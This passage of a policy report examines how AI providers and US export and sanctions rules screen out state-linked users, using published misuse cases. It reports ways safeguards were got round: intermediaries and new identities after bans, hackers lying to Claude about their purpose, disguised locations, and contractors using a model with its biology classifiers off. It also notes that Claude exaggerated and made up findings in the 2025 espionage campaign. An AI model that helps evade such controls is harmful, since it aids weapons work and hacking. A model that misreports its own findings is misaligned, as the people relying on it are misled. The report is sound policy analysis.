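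Anthropic is even stricter about resale. A security firm can apply to use its approved access for clients if its own staff operate the model and review the work before the client receives it. A company can also apply to sell a defensive product whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet take applications for products that let customers give the model their own instructions. Anthropic doesn't need to identify every final customer under these rules, because those customers never operate the model directly. A malicious client could still receive a report on a computer system's weaknesses.

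The November 2026 chip-access rule addresses the same problem for data centres. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether the data centres' customers are linked to China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A data centre that wants the chips therefore has a strong reason to answer, but the supplier still has to judge whether the answer is true.

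### Why most flags would be wrong

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when the people it looks for are very rare. In a hypothetical example, a provider has 10 million accounts, 200 of which belong to state-linked users. Its screen flags 90% of those 200 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

The screen finds 180 of the 200. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 9,999,800 accounts, which is about 10,000. The share of flags that are right is therefore:

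180 ÷ (180 + 10,000) ≈ 1.8%

If the provider closed every flagged account, it would cut off more than 55 innocent customers for each state-linked user it caught. Investigating each flagged account instead would take one analyst nearly six years, at an hour per account. The 20 state-linked users the screen missed would keep their access.

The invented error rates are also optimistic. State-linked users who expect checks will prepare for them, so the screen may find far fewer than 90% of them. A real screen that looks for links to restricted countries would probably wrongly flag mostly people who were born in those countries, have family there or work with colleagues there.

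If the provider screens only the 4,000 customers who apply for a high-risk capability, such as help writing attack code, the result depends on how many of those applicants are state-linked.

| Accounts screened | State-linked users among them | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10 million | 200 | 180 | About 10,000 | 1.8% |
| 4,000 applicants | 20 | 18 | About 4 | 82% |
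| 4,000 applicants | 2 | 1.8 on average | About 4 | 31% |

Screening just the applicants for a dangerous capability makes flags more reliable only if state-linked users are more common among them than among all customers. If they were equally common in both groups, 98% of flags would still be wrong. The capability seems likely to attract state-linked users when they cannot get the same help elsewhere, but nobody outside the companies appears to have measured this.

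The number of false alarms falls whether or not that assumption holds. With only four mistaken flags, someone could telephone each applicant and ask for more evidence. The provider could also use a much stricter screen. One that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate applicants would delay about 200 people, but it would wrongly flag half a million if the provider ran it on everyone.

The drawback is that the provider no longer looks for state-linked users who never apply. If 20 of the 200 want the high-risk capability, the other 180 remain ordinary customers.

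### Proposals to make cloud companies check

Banks have long had to verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government extend this duty to companies that rent out computing power for AI. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify who was renting their most advanced chips.

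Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers whose total number of calculations exceeds a threshold. Cloud companies could estimate this total without reading anyone's data, because they already bill customers for the hours they use each chip. Above the threshold, the company would identify the customer, keep records and report anyone who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Egan and Heim preferred this to a ban on Chinese cloud customers, arguing that a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, whereas the United States cannot take back an exported chip.

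The threshold is meant to catch developers who train the most advanced models. Egan and Heim expressly left the use of finished models out of their proposal. Someone who asks an existing model about a pathogen needs very little computing power, and Avellar and Grunewald write that the computing needed for some weapons work "may not be exceptionally large". A volume threshold therefore spares most innocent customers, but it would also miss many of the users a ban on weapons-relevant use is meant to stop.

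In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. Foreign resellers of their services would have to run similar checks. Cloud companies would also have to report some foreign customers who trained large AI models that might help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Secretary could restrict accounts held by particular people or from particular countries.

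The department does not appear to have made the rule final by December 2026. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on an older order, which he signed the day before his first term ended and does not appear to have revoked, so the department could probably still make those checks final.

The rule would probably not cover a provider that sells only access to a finished model. It applies to services on which customers can run software of their choice, and a customer who only sends questions to a model does not choose the software. A cloud company would also have to establish which customers were foreign before it could check them, so it would have to ask Americans for some evidence too.

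Avellar and Grunewald propose that exporters or accredited auditors carry out the checks, because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The exporters or auditors would file standard reports on a BIS platform. Software would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records, and BIS staff would read the high-risk reports. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest that cloud companies share warning signs about customers, as banks do about fraud, because a customer may divide its work among several companies. Sharing would make correct warnings more useful, but it could spread one company's mistake to the others.

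### How Anthropic and OpenAI vet users

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily check some of their users. Both companies keep strict safeguards on their general services and loosen some of them for customers who pass a review. In version 5.1, Anthropic still offers Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted users, according to its *Made with Fable 5.1*.

Since October 2026, Anthropic has divided its Cyber Verification Program into three tiers. Previously all approved users had the same access.

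| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack code | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer |
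| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants in every tier go through an identity or business check and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a security firm also needs outside proof of its standing, such as a recognised testing accreditation or public credit for finding a recent software flaw. A smaller firm without such proof can show that it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers and has done recent work for a client. The US government helps review every application for Specialized Access.

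Anthropic does not list citizenship among the conditions for any tier. A British hospital's security team, which the late-June approvals did not cover, could therefore apply on the same published terms as an American one. The form's category for government testing teams is not limited to the US government. Anthropic could still reject a foreign government's team, since it doesn't promise to approve everyone who meets the conditions.

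Other conditions cover the period after approval. Organisations must confirm that they use strong login protection and replace API keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. For the two higher tiers, they must also run background checks on staff. They may add people without applying again, but only from the team they named. As with the list of approved organisations in June, Anthropic largely relies on each employer to know its own staff.

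OpenAI launched its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individual members go through a government-ID check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September they have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device to keep their extra access. OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. On its application form for organisations, OpenAI says it does not expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

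Vetting for biology relies more on institutions. OpenAI asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The institution also agrees to report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and the terms cover internal reporting channels, controls on insiders and a named person who oversees access. These conditions address a weakness in any identity check. A scientist at a respected university who secretly works for a foreign weapons programme would pass every check on her identity and employer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that insiders can bypass both verification and monitoring.

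In August 2026, Anthropic was still building its biology programme with the US government. It said its Fable models would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development in the meantime. Most biologists, whatever their nationality or purpose, therefore had to use its less capable Opus models.

### Should providers vet only for dangerous capabilities?

The base-rate example shows the main reason to vet only people who want a dangerous capability. A provider can examine a few thousand applicants properly while leaving millions of other customers their privacy. Applicants also tend to have evidence to offer. A professional security tester can produce certificates and client references, whereas someone who wants help with a cover letter has no reason to have proof of good character. The provider can also judge foreign applicants by their work instead of their nationality.

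Vetting helps only if people without approval cannot get the dangerous help, so the safeguards on the general model have to work. A state-linked user has no reason to apply for Mythos if someone finds a general way around the safeguards on Fable, or if he can download a comparable tool. Chan and colleagues cite a survey of biological AI tools in which 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

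Safeguards strict enough to make vetting worthwhile also block many people with good reasons to ask. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. Approval can be quick. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, security practitioner Graham Helton recounts running into a block in Anthropic's coding tool and receiving approval a few days after applying.

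In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, an applicant complained that the company had rejected him even though he had passed the identity check. According to the reply, the programme allowed no retries or appeals, and OpenAI could not explain the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, and neither company appears to publish figures on how many applicants it rejects or how many approved users later turn out to be dangerous.

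Providers' decisions about who gets access matter more as the models improve. An independent researcher in Nairobi may find it harder to prove her credentials than a consultancy in London would, and if a provider wrongly rejects her, she has no public authority to complain to. A government could require providers to give reasons and hear appeals, but full explanations would also help dangerous applicants improve their next attempt.

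The biggest limitation for state-linked users is that many may never need a restricted capability. Chan and colleagues expect state programmes to gain relatively less from AI than beginners because they already have experts, though even modest help to them could matter more. Experts are also likely to ask narrower questions, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary professional work. The engineer in Dubai may want a model only to fix errors in simulation software and translate technical manuals, and neither company's cyber or biology programme would require her to apply for that.

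## What do recorded cases show about state-linked users?

The engineer in Dubai is invented, but AI companies have published accounts of real users much like her. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ investigators who look for misuse, close accounts and publish some of what they find. In the best-documented cases, the investigators noticed what a user was doing before they knew who the user was. Closing accounts often failed to keep users out.

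### The chikungunya case

The fullest evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers activity that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, from dating scams to missile software. Five of the cases concern biology. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its products to develop biological weapons.

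In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus more harmful. Mosquitoes carry the virus, which can cause severe pain for months. Such research can help vaccine developers, and the applicants appeared to be civilians, but Anthropic investigated further because they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

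Investigators connected the request to an online intermediary that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many of the scientists were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions, in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. Anthropic banned all the accounts it had linked to the intermediary, worked with partners to take down the networks that carried the intermediary's traffic, and told the authorities and other affected AI companies.

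The platform's operator returned within days and was developing the platform again under new identities within weeks. The scientists could still reach Claude in the meantime. Anthropic says its classifier had blocked every exchange about the original application, but Claude later helped edit written results from the same research. The company inferred from those results that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal.

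Anthropic said it had disrupted every operation it described, according to The National (2026). In this case the disruption was brief.

### The other biological cases

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to study how a dangerous form of bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher was in a country Anthropic does not serve, seemed to belong to a credible institution, and exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic does not describe a military link. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mostly clerical help with planning and data analysis, and that the project was at a very early stage.

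In the third case, a customer of another intermediary used a much stronger model, Opus 5, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for poxvirus research at a state-associated laboratory. The classifiers did not block it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. Both researchers worked in state-supported programmes and described largely medical aims. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through because it was designed to keep novices away from known weapons that could kill on a large scale. The company banned the accounts under its restriction on access from unsupported countries, so it did not have to decide whether anyone was working on a weapon.

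Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have served harmful purposes. Blocking everyone at those institutions would therefore mostly have stopped harmless research, as the base-rate arithmetic predicts.

### Military targeting and weapons engineering

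An Iran-linked user had Claude help compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces in the region. The material was public and included the names of American personnel from captions to military photographs and the identifiers that ships and aircraft broadcast. The user also collected published information about weaknesses in shipboard equipment. Anthropic banned the account and shared what it knew with government authorities. Anthropic does not say whether anyone used the handbooks.

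The same account developed software for Iranian state systems, which strengthens the case that the user worked for the state. But export controls on technology would have been a poor way to stop the naval work, because they exempt published information.

Anthropic describes six further cases involving conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In the Yemen case, a team in the north of the country used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the team's requests, but not all. The team test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the team had built simulation software that it could run without Claude.

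The users' links to governments vary. One Chinese user drafted a proposal for an anti-torpedo system that a defence manufacturer could offer to the Chinese navy, but Anthropic could not identify the organisation behind the account. Another, who built software for choosing which air defences to attack first, had links to research institutions including the Chinese army's Academy of Military Sciences. A Russian team designing attack drones said it had defence ministry funding, but Anthropic could not confirm this and thinks the team were freelancers.

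### The espionage campaign of 2025

In the best-known case, in mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude coding tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, so the hackers had to check its results.

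The hackers had lied to Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic detected them because they kept up the attack for so long. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, banning accounts as it found them and warning victims. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but does not explain in its report how it reached that conclusion.

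### Mass querying by Chinese AI companies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for more than 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000.

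These are Anthropic's allegations against competitors, and Fortune (2026) reported them as allegations. AI companies routinely distil their own models, and asking a model for coding help is not weapons-relevant use. The campaigns are still useful evidence of how a well-funded organisation behaves when a provider tries to keep it out.

The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic spotted the campaigns because many accounts sent nearly identical requests aimed at the same few abilities. It then used technical records to trace the accounts to companies, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers.

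In September, Anthropic accused all three companies again. It counted more than 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, more than 23 million by Moonshot between May and July, and more than 12 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July. Some of the growth may reflect better detection, but the February bans did not stop Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' questions to Claude. One such customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, thought he was using Moonshot's Kimi model to analyse surveillance footage of one person. Another was working with data from an agency of Russia's defence ministry. If Anthropic is right, these state-linked users reached an American model without trying to, and a law against knowingly evading an American restriction would not cover them.

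### What OpenAI and Google have found

Reports by OpenAI and Google support some of Anthropic's conclusions about how state-linked users behave, but they cannot confirm its biological cases because they describe other kinds of misuse.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. Both probably operated from China, where OpenAI does not allow access. The first group probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The second used the vocabulary of China's police, but OpenAI could not establish which institution it belonged to. Most of their social media posts got little or no response.

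Google's evidence is mainly about hacking. In the last quarter of 2025, government-backed groups used AI especially to research targets and trick people into giving them access, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Google (2026) had not seen such groups attack AI models directly, but it had often blocked attempts by private organisations around the world to copy its models.

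By May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". *Google says AI-powered cyberattacks are already here* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists China, North Korea and Russia as the countries whose state-backed groups were using it. Google also reported that criminals, not a state, had what it believes is the first attack code developed with AI help for a previously unknown software flaw.

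### How much the reports leave out

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies that failed to keep these users out. They choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says it picked the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. It does not say how many state-linked users it has banned, so nobody can calculate how often its methods work or how many innocent people it bans by mistake.

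Outsiders can check some cases better than others. Anthropic's account of a Russian espionage group fits earlier public reporting, and Microsoft had already described one of the group's methods in July. For the biological cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the researchers, their institutions and their countries. It had good reason to, since exposure could endanger scientists who may have done nothing wrong, but readers cannot verify the military and government links themselves.

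Anthropic also has a stake in how people interpret the evidence. It supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation strengthens the case for them. It presents the biological cases as a reason to limit the strongest biology abilities to vetted users, which it already planned to do. A company with other policies might have chosen different examples, though that doesn't make the cases untrue.

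The biggest gap in the recorded cases is that they leave out users who were never caught. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic learned of from an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors had obtained an API key and were using models for work outside their assignments. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic fixed the problem within hours of the tip, but its own monitoring had evidently missed it. Although nothing suggests that the contractors worked for a state, a careful state-linked user could presumably have gone unnoticed too.

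### Did behaviour or identity give users away?

| Case | State link, according to Anthropic | What drew attention | After the bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya platform | Research planned at a military institute | A blocked request | Operator returned within days |
| Bird-flu researcher | No specific link described | Not explained | No return reported |
| Naval targeting | Iran-linked; same account built software for state systems | Not explained | No return reported |
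| Yemen rocket team | No specific link described | An internal investigation into weapons work | Team kept software that runs without Claude |
| 2025 espionage | Chinese state-sponsored group | A sustained attack | No return reported |
| Mass querying | Commercial companies | Similar requests across many accounts | All three companies accused again |

When Anthropic explains how it first noticed a user, it almost always cites what the user was doing. Even its evidence of identity often came from what users typed. The chikungunya application showed where the work would take place. A Russian user buying equipment for defence customers described himself as a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, and someone compiling files on religious leaders told Claude he was an information security officer for the Chinese state. These users themselves revealed a link to a state, which a provider's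 records usually don't show.

Identity checks may still be useful. Anthropic does not say whether any of these users had passed one, and a genuine passport would have shown that many of them came from countries the company does not serve. Reports on misuse also leave out anyone a check turned away at the start. Anthropic now combines the two methods. When an account seems to operate from an unsupported country, the company's systems can require proof of identity, and the company bans users who fail to provide it.

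Monitoring behaviour also misses some cases. The classifier did not flag most of the toxin research, and the Russian buyer's requests for price quotes and supplier lists each looked routine. Anthropic concludes that for advanced biology it also needs to know who its users are and where they work, and to keep some record of what they do. But some honest customers pay for a service that stores nothing, which conflicts with keeping such a record.

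### What does closing an account achieve?

The chikungunya operator is the clearest example of someone coming back, but there are others. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes the return of an influence operation that was probably Russian.

A banned user who returns has to spend money and effort setting up new accounts, and work stops in the meantime. For a team that has just fired a rocket and wants to know why it failed, a week without the AI it uses for software engineering could matter. But no company appears to have measured how much bans set users back, and a government can bear the expense and delay more easily than a private user can.

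Some users also need the provider only temporarily. The Yemen team's simulation software works without Claude, as does a telephone surveillance system a consultant built with Claude's help for Mali's intelligence service. The Chinese user who worked on attacking air defences already ran another model on his own network. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also found that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work.

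Blocking dangerous requests seems to work for longer than banning accounts, because the block still applies when the user returns under another name. The bird-flu researcher had thousands of exchanges with Claude but got help only from the weaker models. Anthropic says Zhipu, another Chinese AI company, gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills because the safeguards kept spoiling the results. Zhipu then turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, whose safeguards its staff thought were weaker. A government that relied on blocking requests would therefore need every comparable provider to do it.

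### Had the scientists broken any law?

The hackers broke the law of the countries where their victims were. The Russian buyer wrote briefings that openly described how to evade European trade controls. Prosecutors rarely get written evidence of intent like this. The biologists are much harder to accuse of a crime.

At least three of the five biological cases involved research with government support or a state-associated laboratory. If the work was lawful where the researchers lived, they broke only Anthropic's terms of service, apart from any fraud in opening the accounts. The Biological Weapons Convention and section 175 both allow peaceful research. A scientist's own government would have little reason to prosecute work it was paying for.

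Anthropic does not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. It did not know whether the chikungunya research was meant for a weapon, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One of the toxin researchers told Claude to keep the names of the agents vague in progress reports. That shows a wish for secrecy, but the researcher may have wanted to protect an unpublished discovery or follow an employer's rules.

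The researchers themselves may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic points to Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors had not told them the programme's aim. If a modern programme worked the same way, a scientist could honestly tell a provider that her research was peaceful. Even a complete record of her conversations might contain no evidence of a weapon, so the provider would have to judge the institute she worked for.

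## Do denied-party lists keep out the right users?

Governments publish denied-party lists of people and organisations that companies may not deal with, or may deal with only under a licence. Many foreign weapons institutes are on these lists, so a provider that checks its customers against them does not have to work out from a conversation about viruses whether a scientist's employer builds weapons. The lists work best against organisations that the government knows about and that use their own names. Front companies, contractors and universities are often missing.

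### What each American list forbids

BIS keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies, institutes and individuals that it considers a threat to US national security or foreign policy. An exporter needs a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by the EAR, usually including ordinary items that other buyers can get freely. BIS also keeps a Military End-User List of organisations that support certain foreign armed forces. For Chinese organisations on that list, an exporter needs a licence only for specified types of technology.

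The Treasury Department's list of Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons is much stricter. Banks must freeze a blocked person's assets in the United States, and Americans may not supply that person with "funds, goods, or services" without permission. The list combines many sanctions programmes. One, based on a 2005 executive order, covers people who spread weapons of mass destruction or give material support to those who do. Another, from 2015, covers serious cyberattacks from abroad.

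| List | What needs permission | Does it cover using a model through an account? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exports, usually of any item under the EAR | Probably not |
| Military End-User List | Exports, in China's case only of specified technology | Probably not |
| Treasury's blocked persons | Almost all dealings, including services | Almost certainly |

Some official lists place few restrictions on private companies. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, to which it added Tencent in January 2025, mainly restricts the Pentagon's own purchases.

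### Why sanctions cover model access better

The two BIS lists restrict exports, and giving someone access to a model is probably not an export. Zhipu, the Chinese company that Anthropic accused of trying to copy Claude's abilities, has been on the Entity List since January 2025. Anthropic would have needed a licence to send Zhipu a model's weights, but probably not to let Zhipu use the model. If Zhipu were on the Treasury's list, giving it access would be a prohibited service.

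The Moscow institute that developed the Novichok nerve agents has been on both lists. BIS put it on the Entity List in August 2020, and the State Department, which can also block weapons proliferators, blocked it in March 2021. Between those dates, an American company needed a licence to send the institute a laboratory pump, but could probably have sold it routine online services without a licence, unless the company knew the services would support weapons work.

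Ignorance is also a weaker defence under sanctions law, because the Treasury can fine a company that did not know its customer was blocked.

The emergency-powers law behind most sanctions exempts "informational materials", which complicates the use of denied-party lists. The Treasury reads the exemption narrowly. Its regulations generally do not exempt material that did not fully exist when the customer ordered it, and a model composes each answer on request. Congress also excluded information controlled for export for non-proliferation reasons, so a controlled method for producing a pathogen would not qualify under any reading. A court that read the exemption more broadly, as two did for TikTok, might protect a blocked person's ordinary questions, which are a large part of what state-linked users ask.

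### How the 50% rule counts owners

The Treasury's 50% rule is meant to stop blocked companies from avoiding sanctions by setting up unlisted subsidiaries. JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* explains that sanctions extend to any entity in which blocked persons, individually or together, directly or indirectly own at least 50%.

The table applies the rule to the hypothetical Dubai firm whose Brazilian engineer works on another country's missiles, now assuming that some of the firm's owners are blocked.

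| Blocked persons' holdings | Is the firm blocked? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One owns 30% of the firm and another owns 25% | Yes | Together they own 55% |
| One owns 49% of the firm | No | The holding is below 50% |
| One owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of the firm | Yes | The holding company is itself blocked, so its entire 50% counts |
| One owns 49% of a holding company, which owns all of the firm | No | The holding company is not blocked, so none of its shares count |

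The firm in the third row is blocked even though the blocked person's indirect stake is only 25% (half of a half), while the firm in the fourth row, where the stake is 49%, is not.

The Treasury also does not treat a firm as blocked just because a listed person controls it. A listed person can own 49% of a firm and choose every director without the firm being blocked, though the Treasury advises caution about such firms and can add them to the list by name.

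British sanctions law can reverse the answers in the first two rows. It covers a firm that one listed person controls, even if that person owns less than half the shares, but it does not normally add together the holdings of separate owners. What counts as control is hard to decide. In *Mints v National Bank Trust* (2023), English appeal judges accepted that a literal reading of the law might place every company in Russia under Vladimir Putin's control.

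Neither country's rule would affect the Dubai firm as originally described. The missile programme is its client and owns none of its shares.

### BIS's Affiliates Rule

The Entity List had no ownership rule until September 2025, so a legally separate subsidiary could buy what its listed parent could not. Kelley Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) notes that some companies formed affiliates for this purpose. BIS listed the Chinese server maker Inspur in March 2023 but did not list six of its subsidiaries until March 2025.

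The Affiliates Rule was supposed to make that second step unnecessary. Under the rule, Entity List restrictions would apply automatically to any entity at least 50% owned by listed parties, counting indirect and combined holdings as the Treasury does (BIS, Federal Register, 2025). The rule also covers affiliates of organisations on the Military End-User List and of some blocked persons. If the owners face different restrictions, the strictest apply, even when they come from the owner with the smaller stake, according to Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026).

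If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a customer but cannot find out how much, it must investigate further or apply for a licence, as Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* explains.

National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out that the rule does not count board seats or management rights and covers only foreign entities. A listed institute could therefore own all of a Delaware company without the rule applying to the company. The company would still need any licence required to send controlled items to its owner.

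The rule was in force for only about six weeks. In November 2025 the United States suspended it for a year in exchange for China suspending its restrictions on rare earth exports. The rule is still suspended as of December 2026, because BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the trade truce (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027*, 2026). BIS has not changed the rule's content, and it will return after 10 January unless BIS acts again (Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*, 2026).

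In a 2025 notice, BIS suspended all of the rule's changes. Crowell & Moring advises exporters that they must still investigate unclear ownership during the suspension, which is hard to reconcile with the notice. Even so, an exporter that ignores a listed part-owner takes a risk, because the older rules forbid it to supply a listed company through someone else.

BIS estimated that the first year's suspension would spare exporters 245 licence applications. That seems very low for a rule that covers every majority-owned foreign affiliate of thousands of listed parties. BIS may have expected most exporters to drop a doubtful customer instead of applying for a licence. If so, the rule would affect many more customers than the estimate suggests.

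The rule would change little for users of AI models even if it were in force, because it only extends restrictions on exports. It would matter more for companies that buy chips or receive model weights.

### Bars that providers set themselves

Anthropic adopted its own ownership rule a few weeks before BIS did. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars organisations, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic reasoned that a company under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever its staff would prefer. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the regional policy part of the contract, so the company can enforce it without waiting for a government to list anyone.

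The Treasury's rule applies only if an owner is on the list, but Anthropic's applies if the owner is headquartered in a restricted country. Anthropic's rule would therefore block a Singapore company owned by an unlisted group in Beijing, while the Treasury's would not. It also covers new front companies as soon as they open, if their ownership is visible. However, it blocks ordinary businesses with owners in those countries too, such as game studios and shoe exporters.

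A new version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), it covers companies registered or headquartered in an unsupported country, and companies mainly controlled by people or organisations from one. An employee of a Moscow firm may not use Claude for work even while living in a country that Anthropic serves. The Russian newspaper describes this as a clarification of existing rules, not a new ban.

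Nationality alone is not supposed to bar anyone from using Claude. A Russian citizen who works for an independent company in a supported country may use it, according to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян*. Enforcement may be inconsistent, however. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that some users said they lost their accounts after verifying their identity with a Chinese passport, while others kept theirs. Those who lost their accounts may have been connecting from China, which alone would exclude them.

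OpenAI's published list of supported countries and territories leaves out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It restricts where people use the service, and OpenAI does not appear to publish an ownership test like Anthropic's. A Chinese group's office in Singapore may therefore be eligible for ChatGPT but not for Claude. A lawyer quoted in CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* called Anthropic's bar the first formal, public prohibition of its kind by a major American AI company.

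Some of the companies targeted by Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms got access to Claude anyway. In July 2026, Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*, relaying the Financial Times, reported that the Chinese financial group Ant and TikTok's parent ByteDance had reached Claude, allegedly through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and software that disguises a user's location. This reportedly broke Anthropic's terms but no American or Chinese law. The ban's wording already covered customers who come through a cloud service, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. But Anthropic failed to spot the users or remove them in time, and it responded by improving its detection, as Chang (2026) reported in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route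 around Claude restrictions*.

Strict enforcement costs a provider money. In November 2026, ahead of its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic disclosed that customers it had caught breaking its usage policies or commercial terms produced 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of the year. Total revenue was $33.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), so those customers paid roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. The figure covers many kinds of breach, including unauthorised resale and use in unsupported countries, according to Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*. Anthropic says it takes time to find and block offenders, who keep paying until then.

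Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September, and many owners of Russian accounts lost access in October. A company that is slow to enforce its own terms keeps the revenue and faces no fine, but one that serves a blocked person can face a penalty and bad publicity.

### Users that no list names

A front company can operate for years before a government lists it. According to the US Treasury, China's Ministry of State Security set up Wuhan Xiaoruizhi in 2010 as cover for hacking. The Treasury blocked the company in March 2024. The ministry does not appear to be on the Treasury's list, so the 50% rule would not have blocked the company even if its ownership had been public.

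Registering a replacement company may take only days. Before officials can list it, they must collect evidence, get several departments to agree and decide whether publishing the listing would expose an intelligence source.

Universities are also difficult to cover, because ownership rules depend on shareholders and universities have none. *The China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, catalogues the military and security links of Chinese institutions, including nearly 100 civilian universities. The Entity List names some of the best-known institutions in it, such as the Harbin Institute of Technology, but apparently far from all.

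Anthropic's review of research at adversarial state institutions suggests that listing every such institution would mostly exclude people who have nothing to do with weapons.

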